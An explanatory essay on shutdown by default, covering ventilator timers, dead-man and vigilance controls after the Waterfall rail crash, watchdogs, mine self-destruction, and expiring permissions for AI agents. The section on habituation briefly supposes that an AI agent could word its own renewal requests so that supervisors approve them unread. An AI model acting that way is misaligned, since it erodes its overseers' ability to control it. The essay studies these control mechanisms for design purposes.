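# Timed and Dead-Man Shutdown of Autonomous Systems, and Whether It Avoids the Act of Switching Off

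## How a process can end without anyone ending it at that moment

A timed or dead-man shutdown stops a machine unless a person or a signal keeps it going. Engineers have built these shutdowns into trains, lawn mowers and computers for decades. Doctors and lawmakers have since considered them for ventilators, which breathe for patients who cannot. Software companies now apply them to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools and permissions.

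The ventilator timer came to wide notice in December 2005, when Israel's parliament passed a law on the treatment of dying patients. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes euthanasia bill*, the timer would run for 24 hours at a time and set off a red light or an alarm after 12 hours. The patient, or a representative, could ask for an extension at any point. If the patient was determined not to have life prolonged, nobody would ask for an extension, and the timer would turn the ventilator off at the end of the cycle.

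An AI agent that answers a company's customer mail might have access to the mailbox for one day at a time. Microsoft sells a product that limits agents' access in a similar way, but the customer's administrator sets how long the access lasts. As the end date approaches, the software notifies the agent's sponsor, a person responsible for the agent. The sponsor can request an extension if company policy permits one, and the request may need approval again. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends on that date.

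Both arrangements have a time limit, a warning, and someone entitled to ask for more time. But when time runs out, the ventilator stops moving air, whereas the agent loses access to the mailbox and the program behind the agent may well keep running.

### Stop on command and stop by default

Most machines stop on command, meaning they shut down only if someone or something orders it. The process runs until, for example, a nurse flips a switch or an operator kills a program. A machine that stops by default shuts down unless someone or something prevents it.

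The difference is clearest when a message fails to arrive. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that has sent out 50 sub-agents, each with a permission that lasts an hour. The coordinating agent starts to produce faulty code and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents go on changing software until their permissions expire, because they have received no order to stop. In the paper's proposed design, a sub-agent can act only by showing a recent signed signal from its parent. If the parent stops sending signals, its sub-agents lose their access within seconds, without having to receive an order. However, a lost signal has the same effect as a deliberate stop, so a network fault can cause a false stop, shutting out a sub-agent that everyone wanted to keep working.

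In a stop on command, the command need not come from a person. The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* contrasts a tripwire, which fires when a monitor detects a particular warning sign, with a switch that fires unless somebody checks in and confirms that all is well. A tripwire is a stop on command in which a detector gives the command, so the system keeps running if the detector misses the sign. The two kinds of switch are easy to confuse. One of the post's examples of a "dead-switch" cuts off public access to an AI system after enough indicators have flagged trouble, which makes it a tripwire by the post's own definition.

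### Four devices that stop a process by default

A *renewal* is the act or signal that lets a process run for another stretch, the *term* is the length of that stretch, and the *renewer* is the person or system entitled to give the renewal.

| Device | What must happen for the process to continue | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | Nothing, until the set time; after that, nothing can extend it | The process ends at the set time |
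| Renewable timer | The renewer resets the timer before the term runs out | The process ends with the term |
| Dead-man switch | Signs of a present, able operator keep arriving | The machine stops, often within seconds |
| Watchdog timer | The working program keeps resetting the timer | The machine restarts or halts |

Anthropic puts a fixed timer on tasks that repeat within a working session in Claude Code, its programming agent. Seven days after it is created, such a task runs one last time and then deletes itself, which limits how long a forgotten task can go on. A user who wants the task to continue for longer has to cancel it and create a new one before the week is out, or choose another kind of scheduling.

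A process on a renewable timer continues past its term only if somebody acts. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes a simple version for AI hardware, in which power for a cluster of processors flows through a switch on a mechanical timer, and the switch cuts the power if no human operator resets the timer. The post also calls this device a "dead-switch", but the operator has to reset the timer to keep the power on, and being present is not enough. Putting a ventilator on such a timer reverses ordinary hospital practice. Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, points out that manufacturers build life-support machines so that they can hardly stop by accident, while a ventilator on a timer needs routine human action to keep going.

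Timers can also be nested. In the framework of *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an owner signs a standing grant that names the agent, the widest range of actions it may take, how often it runs, and a hard expiry date. Before each run, software uses the grant to issue a short-lived permission. The short lifetime limits the damage if a permission leaks, but someone who saw only how often permissions expire could mistake this for frequent human review. The owner signs once, and software keeps issuing permissions until the grant expires, unless the owner revokes it or changes the rules.

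The lever on a walk-behind lawn mower is a dead-man switch. The user holds it against the handle while mowing, and United States law requires the blades to stop within three seconds of its release. Users don't decide from second to second that the mower should keep running. They grip the lever as part of mowing, and the grip shows that someone is there and able to hold on. On mowers where releasing the lever also cuts the engine, a user who has finished the lawn lets go on purpose, so letting go is both a failure to renew and the normal way to switch the machine off.

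A watchdog timer is renewed by software instead of a person. *The Linux Watchdog driver API*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the watchdog on a Linux computer starts when a program opens it and reboots the machine unless the program "pings" it within a set time, which it can do by writing a little data to it. If the software crashes, the pings stop and the machine reboots. Steady pings are evidence that the program works, but not that anyone still wants it to run.

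Claude Code has a mechanism similar to the watchdog, but an AI agent does the renewing. A user can set the agent a repeating task without fixing an interval, and the agent then chooses a delay of between a minute and an hour after each round. If the agent finishes a round without scheduling another or declaring the task finished, the software wakes it once more about 20 minutes later, and ends the repetition if the agent again schedules nothing. Anthropic applies the seven-day limit here too, so a fixed timer ends the task after a week even if the agent keeps renewing it.

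### The human acts that remain

These devices remove the need for a person to act at the moment of stopping, but they still involve four kinds of human act around that moment.

- Someone installs the device, or moves a process onto it. Barilan imagines patients who begin on an ordinary ventilator and move to one with a timer only after an informed request. In Microsoft's product an administrator has to set up the time-limited access before any agent can receive it.
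- Someone chooses the term. This person may be at the bedside or a long way off: a clinical team could pick a period for one patient, while Anthropic picked seven days for every user of the feature.
- Someone answers the alarm or ignores it. On the Israeli plan the light comes on with 12 hours left. Microsoft's warning goes to the agent's sponsor, so it depends on somebody having named one.
- Someone renews, or declines to.

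Declining to renew a ventilator's timer can take considerable work. In *Timers on ventilators* (2005), Ravitsky, who had served on the Israeli committee that drafted the proposal, pictured a term of about a week, long enough for the patient, the family and the medical team to talk. They might agree to extend the ventilation, or to let the machine turn off at the set time provided that the patient was suitably sedated, and someone has to provide the sedation. Renewing is also more than a formality if the patient has to face the question every day. Barilan suggests that some patients would want to go back to an ordinary ventilator for a while, for example when a child's wedding is near, to avoid the strain of choosing.

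The acts involved vary among the four devices. A fixed timer has no renewal for anyone to give or refuse. A simple dead-man switch sounds no alarm, and software resets a watchdog. But someone installed each device, and for each, someone decided how long the process may run without a renewal, even if that was an engineer who chose a three-second limit years earlier.

### What the timer does to the decision

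Suppose that a ventilator's 24-hour timer restarts at eight on Monday morning. The light comes on at eight that evening. At nine, the patient, the family and the doctor agree that the treatment should end. If this were an ordinary ventilator, the doctor would then switch it off. With the timer, the doctor does nothing to the machine, and it stops by itself eleven hours later, at eight on Tuesday morning.

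The timer puts a delay between the decision and the stop, and people now carry out the decision by leaving a button alone. If everyone had reached the same conclusion at nine on Monday morning, an hour into the term, the ventilator would have run for another 23 hours. This *overrun*, the time a process keeps going after the decision that it should stop, is the drawback of waiting for the timer. Part of the decision was made even earlier, when somebody put this patient on a machine that would need an extension every day.

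A person who turns a switch has nearly always decided to turn it, but a timer can run out because the person responsible for renewing it decided not to, forgot, was ill, or sent a renewal that never arrived. Nobody can tell from the stop alone which of these happened. For example, Microsoft's software ends an AI agent's access when its sponsor takes no action, whether the sponsor has concluded that the agent is no longer useful or is on holiday and not reading mail.

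A timed system is designed so that nobody touches it at the moment it stops. Ravitsky wrote that a ventilator with a timer would turn off "without human intervention", and took up another writer's phrase about converting "commissions into omissions". Bioethics Today's *Ding! Time's Up!*, a blog post on the same plan, asked whether people would still see the moment as active euthanasia or, worse, as "euthanasia by robot". Their disagreement over whether anyone has switched the ventilator off depends on whether one considers only the last second or everything from the timer's installation on.

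### Withholding and withdrawing, doing and allowing

People have long argued about cases like this one using medicine's distinction between *withholding* and *withdrawing* treatment. Withholding a treatment means not starting it, or not renewing it when a round ends, while withdrawing means ending a treatment that is under way. A tenant has to leave whether the landlord declines to renew an expired lease, which is like withholding, or evicts the tenant partway through the lease, which is like withdrawing.

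Some medical treatments stop unless someone renews them. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed, takes place in sessions, and a patient who wants to stop can skip the next one. Ventilation is continuous, but a timer can divide it into cycles. *The Dying Patient Law, 2005* forbids withdrawing continuous treatment where this could cause death, but allows carers not to renew treatment given in cycles. It counts a treatment as cyclical if technology has divided it into cycles by advance plan.

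The distinction between *doing* and *allowing* also applies outside medicine. In this sense, a person does something by bringing about an outcome, and allows it by not preventing it when they could have. Someone who pinches out a candle extinguishes it, while someone who sees that the draught from an open window is about to blow it out, and leaves the window open, allows it to go out. The candle is an old image in this debate. Ravitsky reports that Jewish legal writing compares a dying person to a flickering candle that no one should touch.

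The distinction between withholding and withdrawing depends on whether a treatment was already running, while the distinction between doing and allowing depends on how a person's conduct is connected with what happened. People often treat the two distinctions as one. In the Orthodox Jewish tradition, as *Beyond cultural stereotyping* summarises it, withdrawing treatment counts as an active step that shortens life and is unacceptable, while withholding it counts as passive and is permissible under certain conditions. Ravitsky noted in 2005 that courts and bioethicists in most Western countries had rejected the distinction between withholding and withdrawing, although some doctors, patients and families still felt that it mattered.

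A timer makes both questions harder to answer. The ventilator runs until the instant it stops, so the treatment looks ongoing, but its set term has ended and nobody has started another. In the candle case, setting a timer is like opening the window an hour early, knowing that the wind would rise, and then leaving it open.

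## Choosing between a timer, a dead-man switch and a watchdog

A dead-man switch detects pressure on a handle or pedal, and a watchdog timer detects regular pulses from a program. Designers use these signals to infer whether the driver can still drive or the program still does its job. This usually works, but it fails when the pressure or pulses continue even though the driver can't drive or the program isn't working. Railways have decades of experience with this kind of failure.

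### The held pedal and the German Sifa

Steam locomotives carried a fireman who could nearly always stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and trains needed only one person in the cab, and dead-man controls spread with them. In a common design, the driver holds a handle down against a spring. If the driver lets go, the handle rises, which cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes.

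The dead-man handle detects when a driver falls away from the controls or walks off, but not when the driver collapses onto them. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* that a corpse or any heavy enough object could hold down the traditional control as well as a living driver could.

German railways dealt with this through the Sifa (short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or "safety driving circuit"), which requires the driver to keep a pedal or button pressed but release it briefly at least once every 35 seconds. After 30 seconds without a release, a lamp comes on. A horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the train brakes automatically at 35. The driver can release the pedal before the lamp comes on, and each release starts a new cycle. The train also brakes if the pedal stays up for more than five seconds.

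The Sifa therefore adds a renewable timer to a dead-man switch. It stops the train after five seconds if the driver slides off the pedal, or within 35 seconds if the driver slumps onto it. English-speaking railways call such devices vigilance controls. In 2003 several types of train in New South Wales had them, but Sydney's suburban trains did not.

### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003 a four-carriage train left Waterfall, a station south of Sydney, at about 7.13 am with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. Drivers normally alternate between coasting and braking on the line from there, because it runs mostly downhill through tight bends. Soon after clearing the platform, this train went to full power and stayed there. About 70 seconds later it entered a bend at roughly 117 km/h, where the limit was 60, rolled over and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died. According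 to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the guard and all 41 surviving passengers were injured.

The driver, who was 53, had probably collapsed at the controls. The post-mortem found a coronary artery up to 90 per cent blocked, and there was so little blood around his body that his circulation may have stopped before the impact. The investigators also considered whether he might have fallen briefly asleep, because he had just returned from five weeks' leave to shifts that began at 1.12 in the morning. They found the medical evidence more convincing and called his incapacity highly probable. They could not be certain, partly because nobody had yet switched on the train's data recorders, and they had to reconstruct its speed from signal logs and simulations.

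The train, a model called the Tangara, had two dead-man controls, and the driver could use either. He had to keep a handle twisted or hold a pedal in a middle position. Pressing the pedal too lightly or too hard would apply the brakes. This made it harder, but not impossible, for a slumped body to hold the pedal in place by accident. Investigators tested the pedals on this train and five others and found that setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed in place until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, about the weight of a four- or five-kilogram object. The specification set no minimum for this lower force.

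To test whether an unconscious driver could hold the pedal down, the investigators had three police officers of the dead driver's height and weight feign collapse in a simulator. With both feet forward on the pedal, anyone over 110 kg had heavy enough legs to keep it set. Someone of the driver's build, about 118 kg, could do it with one foot if his legs were crossed. Knees wedged under the desk or feet caught under a heater also kept the pedal set. Further tests in the cab of a moving train confirmed the simulator results. The state's Special Commission of Inquiry, which ran alongside the Ministry's investigation, also found that the pedal had stayed set after the driver collapsed, according to the archive catalogue Research Data Australia.

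The railway had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service, one of the railway's instructors wrote to the project manager that if he placed his feet at the front of the plate, the weight of his legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem. In 1991 it conceded that a driver's legs could in theory hold the pedal if the driver weighed more than 115 kg. Risk assessments and proposals followed for more than a decade, but the investigators found no evidence that any had improved the pedal's safety.

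A witness, Anderson, who had examined the brakes of a similar train in 1992, told the inquiry that he had warned in 1992, 1994 and 1999 that the weight of an incapacitated driver's leg could hold the pedal down, and that he had recommended a vigilance control. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a party-political news site that covered the hearings, a rail committee dismissed the proposal because it believed the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot loose. The tests on the moving train are evidence against this.

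The railway's other safeguard was the guard, who rode at the far end of the train and could apply the emergency brake. He noticed something was wrong only when the train failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. He had not been trained to recognise a speeding train. The speed also would not have seemed unusual at first, because 77 of 209 trains had exceeded the speed limits on that stretch over the previous week.

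### What changed afterwards

The Tangara had no vigilance control, and one would probably have prevented the accident. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the type used on Sydney's double-deck intercity trains would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. A Sifa would have applied the brakes no later than about halfway through those 70 seconds. The NSW Ministry of Transport still warned against treating vigilance control as a complete backup, because on another stretch of line a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the shortest cycle ended.

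The Special Commission's final report of January 2005 recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's incapacity. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), published by Australia's national rail safety regulator (ONRSR), records the government's reply that nearly all of the operator's passenger trains now met this standard through a combination of dead-man controls, vigilance controls and trainstops. On an older class that did not, the guard would travel in front with the driver until new trains arrived. Heart checks also became a compulsory part of drivers' medical assessments.

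Another recommendation was for automatic train protection, which slows or stops a train that exceeds its permitted speed. This is a stop on command, with equipment giving the command. It needs no information about the driver, so it would brake a speeding train whether the driver was dead, asleep or careless. It also took far longer to install. According to ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020), 163 of the 177 recommendations were complete and verified by March 2020, but automatic train protection was unfinished. It was forecast to be fitted to the Tangaras in September 2022, more than 19 years after the accident.

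### A sign of presence is different from an able operator

The dead-man system at Waterfall worked correctly when engineers tested it after the crash. It was designed to detect a force on the pedal within certain limits, and that force was present. The railway had taken the force as proof that a driver was in control, and had relied on it so heavily that other safeguards, including its medical standards for drivers, were based on the assumption that the dead-man system could not fail.

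Routine checks could not have exposed the mistake. Drivers tested the basic operation of the system each day, and every 90 days an engineer put a foot over the pedal and pressed until a light came on. Both checks confirmed that the pedal worked for an alert person, but not that it would release under someone who had collapsed. Investigators tested that with three heavy volunteers and a simulator. Designers of a dead-man switch can run the same kind of test before it goes into service, by acting out the incapacity it is supposed to detect.

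Operators also defeat these devices on purpose, using an object to give the renewal when giving it themselves is tiring or awkward enough. Some Tangara drivers wedged the handle of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this in the train's rear cab and in all 29 carriages of a random sample. In eight of those carriages, someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the handle from slipping. The investigators had no evidence that the driver at Waterfall ever did this. Drivers had complained of injuries resembling repetitive strain from the dead-man controls, which suggests one reason for the practice. Some people in powerboats similarly clip the engine cut-off cord to the boat instead of to themselves.

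### When renewing becomes a reflex

The Sifa prevents a dead weight from holding the pedal, but it requires the driver to repeat the same movement at regular intervals for hours. With practice, people can make such a movement with very little attention. After this *habituation*, the renewals continue but no longer show that the driver is alert.

Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 German train drivers, who said they worked the Sifa "instinctively" after a couple of days and that it was "second nature" after some months. In the cab, most released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp came on, and kept up this rhythm while concentrating on other things. Some interviewees described drivers who closed their eyes, snored or let their heads drop but still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded.

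The researchers then looked for the same thing in the laboratory by putting people in a dark, soundproof chamber for 160 minutes with a real Sifa pedal and horn. They had them keep their eyes closed and recorded their brain activity. One person whose recording showed long spells of drowsiness and light sleep kept releasing the pedal at intervals of well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. Around each release, the brain became active for a moment, as if waking, and then often sank back within seconds. Each release was therefore evidence only that the person was awake at that moment, and a train can pass a red signal before the next release.

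Practice may even make it easier to work the device while drifting in and out of sleep. Cassel, Ehrig and colleagues compared 12 train drivers who knew the Sifa well with 12 truck drivers who did not. Nine of the train drivers fell into light sleep at least once, against four of the truck drivers, yet the train drivers worked the device better. Both groups were small, and the two professions differ in more than their experience with the Sifa. The experiments were also far duller than working in a real cab, so they show that people can work the device in this state, but not how often drivers do.

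However, some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In an earlier trial by the German researchers, people drove cars at night on monotonous roads while working a simulated Sifa. Their driving became markedly worse, but they kept operating the device satisfactorily, even without training.

A renewal is harder to give by reflex when the prompt for it is unpredictable. After serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep while still working the pedal, the East German railway introduced a version of the Sifa with a light that came on at random times and distances, which the driver had to acknowledge by pressing a button. Another way is to take the renewal from the work itself. On the trains that Sydney fitted with "task-linked" vigilance, any use of certain driving controls resets the timer, and the driver gets a warning only after not using them for a while. This spares an active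 driver an extra task. But the driver at Waterfall probably put the train to full power as his last act, and a task-linked device would have reset its timer in response.

The same problem can arise wherever someone renews often and rarely has a reason to refuse. A person who has to extend an AI agent's access every morning may start to approve the requests without reading them, and an agent that words its own requests can make them easier to approve unread. The log would still show a renewal every day, as the Sifa registered a release every 15 seconds. A designer who shortens the term to supervise the agent more closely may get more renewals but less thought about each one.

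### Mines that destroy themselves

Nobody renews a fixed timer, so it can't fail because someone falls asleep at a control or wedges it in place. Armies use fixed timers in land mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery, because they may be unable to collect the mines afterwards. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires these mines, if they are anti-personnel, to have two separate ways of expiring. The same applies to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless they are in a marked and guarded area.

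The first is self-destruction, in which the mine blows itself up. Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to do this within 30 days. The second is self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs, such as its battery, runs out permanently. Together, the two must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 able to function after 120 days. Of 1,000 activated mines, up to 100 may therefore still be intact after 30 days, and if 100 are, self-deactivation must have disabled at least 99 of them by day 120.

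Self-destruction and self-deactivation complement each other because they fail in different ways. A mine needs a working clock and a working detonator to self-destruct, and a fault in either leaves it in the ground. Self-deactivation needs neither, since the battery runs down even if the rest of the mine is faulty. But a mine with a dead battery looks like a live one, so the people who clear the ground have to treat it as live.

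Self-destruct timers on mines have failed often enough in the field to leave mines that people had to clear. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. A contractor clearing one part of the battlefield in Kuwait later found well over a thousand that had not destroyed themselves. That count covers only some of the ground, so it doesn't give an overall failure rate, and it doesn't show how many of the mines could still have exploded.

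Even a timer that works perfectly responds only to elapsed time. A mine set to self-destruct after 15 days stays armed for all 15 even if a ceasefire begins on the second day, and it destroys itself on schedule even if the army that laid it still depends on the minefield.

### Who resets the watchdog

The supervised program may reset the watchdog itself, or a small helper program on the same computer may do it. Both arrangements work well against crashes, and the second also catches a computer too overloaded to run the helper.

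A watchdog can miss a serious failure because sending a reset is usually one of the simplest things a program does, and it can keep working when almost everything else has failed. Suppose a program reads a thermometer once a second, adjusts a heater and then resets the watchdog. If the thermometer sticks at 15 degrees, the program will keep the heater on while the room gets hotter. Every step runs on time, so the watchdog never trips. If programmers instead put the reset in a separate routine that runs on its own schedule, the main program can hang while that routine keeps sending resets, much as a flag handle can hold down a dead-man pedal.

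Engineers can make a reset better evidence that the system is working. They can reset the timer only after every important task has reported finishing a round. They can use a "windowed" watchdog, which also trips if a reset arrives too early, and so catches a program that is repeating a short loop too quickly. Some watchdogs give the program a small calculation and accept a reset only if the answer is right. Each of these methods detects more faults than a bare pulse does, but only kinds that someone anticipated, and none would have detected the stuck thermometer.

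A program may also be able to switch its watchdog off. On Linux, it can normally do this by closing its connection to the watchdog. The Linux kernel documentation describes two protections. Some drivers require the program to write a particular character first, so that a crash is not mistaken for a deliberate shutdown. A stricter setting makes it impossible to stop the watchdog once it has started.

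Spacecraft carry a related device called a *command-loss timer*, which is reset by any valid command from Earth. If none arrives in time, the spacecraft tries other settings, such as a backup receiver, until a command gets through. Voyager 2 recovered from a receiver failure this way. Engineers usually class the device as a watchdog, although people on the ground send the resets. It works well because each reset must pass through the radio link whose failure the timer is meant to detect. By contrast, holding down the pedal at Waterfall did not require the driver to be able to drive.

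### Matching the device to the failure

The choice depends on which failure the designer fears. A dead-man switch that also requires periodic releases suits a machine whose operator might collapse or leave while it is dangerous. A watchdog suits a program that might freeze, but one that restarts the machine is meant to keep the process going, so it would be a poor way to end a process that nobody wants any more. A fixed timer is better for something that people may forget or be unable to reach, provided that they can accept an end date that stays the same whatever happens. A renewable timer suits a process that somebody ought to reconsider now and then, as long as that person actually does so.

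Many systems need more than one device, and the Special Commission's demand for two independent defences is sensible outside railways too. The defences should not rely on the same assumption. A second pedal on the Tangara would have added little, because the weight of the driver's legs could have held down both, but a speed limiter would have worked regardless of pressure on the pedals.

| Device | What it needs to keep the process going | What it detects | How it fails |
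|---|---|---|---|
| Held handle or pedal | Steady pressure | That something is pressing on the control | A slumped body or a wedged object supplies the pressure |
| Pedal with periodic release (Sifa) | Pressure, with a brief release at least every 35 seconds | That someone can still make a simple, practised movement | The movement becomes a reflex that a drowsy driver can perform |
| Task-linked vigilance control | Use of the driving controls, or a response to a warning | That someone has recently operated the machine | A wrong or final movement counts as a renewal; danger develops within one term |
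| Renewable timer | A renewal before each term ends | That a renewal arrived | The renewer approves out of habit, or forgets and causes a false stop |
| Fixed timer | Nothing until the set time | That the time has passed | The mechanism breaks and the process continues; the end comes too early or too late for events |
| Watchdog timer | Regular resets from a program | That the part of the program sending resets still runs | A faulty program goes on sending resets, or switches the watchdog off |

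## Setting the term and the stopped state

A device that stops a process by default needs two settings: the term and the *stopped state*, the condition in which it leaves the process and whatever depends on it. A short term limits the overrun, because an unwanted process soon runs out of time. It also requires more renewals, which raises the risk of a false stop because people forget some renewals and networks lose others.

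### Leases

Computer scientists met this trade-off when sharing files over a network. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but the copy becomes outdated when somebody changes the original on the server. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server give the workstation a *lease*, a permission that lapses unless renewed. During the lease, which might last ten seconds, nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval, so its copy stays correct. Once the lease expires, the workstation must renew it before using the copy again.

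If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server can't get its consent, so it waits for the ten-second lease to expire and then allows the change. Expiry requires no message to or from the workstation, so leases are useful for ending the permissions of a system that may be out of reach.

With a term of zero, the workstation would have to check with the server every time it used the file, while with an unlimited term, a crashed workstation could block a change indefinitely. Using measurements from a real system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what a zero term needed. Longer leases would have saved little more. Ten seconds suited computers because they can renew with little effort. A person has to give each renewal some attention, so the term usually needs to be longer.

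Leases also depend on clocks. If the workstation's clock runs slow, the workstation may keep using a lease that has expired on the server. If the clock runs fast, the workstation renews too early, which only adds a few extra messages. In a shutdown timer, a slow clock lengthens the overrun and a fast one ends the process early, which may be the worse error if the process is keeping somebody alive.

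Renewal messages also take time to arrive, so Gray and Cheriton subtract the travel time from the term that the workstation can use. A shutdown timer can do the same by counting from when the renewer sent the renewal. If it counts from arrival, the designer has to add the longest possible delay to the overrun.

### How long the process can run on

Suppose that renewals stop now. The longest possible overrun has three parts:

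1. The last renewal may have come an instant ago, in which case the whole term T remains.
2. The clock may be slow, so the term may end late by the clock error e.
3. The process may need a time d to halt once the term has ended.

The process therefore runs for at most T + e + d. With a term of 60 seconds, a clock error of 2 seconds and a halting time of 5 seconds, the bound is 67 seconds. The actual overrun is often shorter, because part of the term has usually passed when renewals stop. But an owner who can't see the process has to wait the full 67 seconds before treating it as stopped.

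Shortening the term has diminishing returns. A 10-second term lowers the bound to 17 seconds, and halting takes nearly a third of that. On the 24-hour cycle of the Israeli ventilator timer, a few seconds more or less hardly matter.

The clock error depends on how the device measures the term. According to Deochake, an ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or about a thousandth of a second a minute. An error of 2 seconds in a one-minute term would more likely come from a difference between two clocks, for example when one computer writes an expiry time into a permission and another reads it.

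The halting time is easy to underestimate because a train needs distance to brake and an AI agent may have set work in motion elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels an agent's task, revokes its permission and detects that its program has exited. A message the agent had already queued can still cause a remote program to turn a reservation into a completed transaction. The halting time has to include any such delayed effect.

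For many agents, nobody can give a firm figure for the halting time, d. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls in current software for running agents, found that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the cooperation of the program doing it, and that only killing a process is forced. If the halting time depends on cooperation, T + e + d is an estimate rather than a bound. When evidence is missing, Zhu and Wang's protocol reports the result as "indeterminate", even after a long wait.

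The bound also starts only when renewals stop. If an agent begins making mistakes at noon and its supervisor notices and stops renewing at two, the agent can run for up to 67 seconds beyond those two hours.

The acceptable overrun depends on what the process can do in the meantime. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes shorter maximum terms for riskier permissions, for example 60 minutes for reading data and 20 for changing it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) counts the term in actions instead of minutes. An action limit needs no clock and suits a fast agent, which could do a lot of damage in 60 seconds. However, an idle agent would keep its unused actions indefinitely, so a designer may want a time limit as well.

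### How often the process stops by mistake

Suppose a person has to renew a process every day and misses one renewal in 1,000 by mistake. The chance of getting through 30 days without a miss is 0.999^30, or about 0.970, so the chance of at least one false stop in that time is about 3 per cent. Over a year it is about 31 per cent. A company with 100 such processes should expect around three false stops a month.

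With the same miss rate and other terms, the trade-off looks like this:

| Term | Renewals in 30 days | Longest overrun, before adding e and d | Chance of a false stop in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720 | 1 hour | 51% |
| 1 day | 30 | 1 day | 3% |
| 1 week | 4 | 1 week | 0.4% |

The miss rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but a reasonable starting point. It is the basic error rate for carrying out a known procedure in *SPAR-H*, a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes for estimating human error at power plants. Analysts then adjust the rate for stress, lack of time and other conditions. A designer with records of real renewals should use those instead.

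The table also assumes that people miss the same share of renewals whatever the term, which is doubtful for very long terms. Logitech's Mac software needed a valid digital certificate to run. According to PC Gamer's *An expired certificate led to the Logitech app going down*, the company renewed the certificate in January 2021 and let it expire five years later, and the software stopped working. Renewing once every five years gives people few chances to forget, but they don't form a habit of doing it, and the person who did it last time may have left.

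When software gives the renewals, the designer can measure the trade-off. Deochake, whose design makes an agent's permissions depend on a regular signal, simulated a network that lost 10 per cent of the signals. Tolerating signals up to 30 seconds old instead of 10 cut the share of legitimate requests that failed from 1.11 to 0.15 per cent, but added 20 seconds to the possible overrun.

### A second chance to renew

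An alarm before the term ends gives people a second chance to renew. If they forget to renew once in 1,000 times and, independently, miss the alarm once in 1,000 times, they miss both chances once in a million. With daily renewal, the risk of a false stop in 30 days falls from 3 per cent to 0.003 per cent.

Missing the renewal and missing the alarm are seldom independent events. A manager who missed the renewal because of a fever will probably miss the alarm too, and an alarm sent by email fails along with the mail server. The relevant figure is the probability of missing the alarm *given* that the renewer has already missed the renewal, which may be far higher than one in 1,000.

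Nuclear engineers use a method called THERP to adjust for this. As Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, explain, it has five levels of dependence between one human error and the next, each with its own equation. Applied to the daily renewal, the standard equations give these results:

| Dependence | Chance of missing the alarm after missing the first chance | Chance of a false stop in 30 days |
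|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Low | 5% | 0.15% |
| Moderate | 14% | 0.4% |
| High | 50% | 1.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 3% |

Even low dependence makes a false stop about 50 times as likely as it would be under independence. The equations are rough, and Yang and Park set out to improve them with experimental data. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* argues that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often and that overusing it distorts their estimates. But two reminders to one person about one renewal obviously share causes of failure, so it is safer to assume some dependence here.

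Technical backups can also fail together when they share a cause of failure. In another of Deochake's simulations, each agent passed the signals on to three randomly chosen peers. If losses had been independent, 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests would have failed, but 10.8 per cent did, because about a tenth of the agents were in groups that no signal could reach. When each agent passed the signals to five peers, no legitimate requests failed.

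A single event can also make many machines need a person at once, and a team large enough for an ordinary day's requests may then be far too small. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

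A second chance works better when it goes to a different person by a different route, and a designer should check that the repair route is separate too. Cult of Mac (2026) quoted Logitech's explanation that the expired certificate had also disabled the software's built-in updater, so users had to download the repair manually. Logitech (2026) offered the repair on 8 January and marked the incident as resolved three days later.

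### Where it is safe to stop

A stopped state is safe only if it can last without anything the shutdown removes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an oil train that an engineer parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. The engineer had not applied enough hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed the engine running to maintain their pressure. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

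Where a train stops matters too. If a passenger on a modern London Underground train pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes come on. If a passenger pulls it between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides what to do, because passengers can get out more safely at the next platform than in a tunnel.

An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-flight. When the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order allowed planes already in the air to continue to their next planned landing. A timer on an aircraft could likewise prevent the next take-off without interrupting the current flight.

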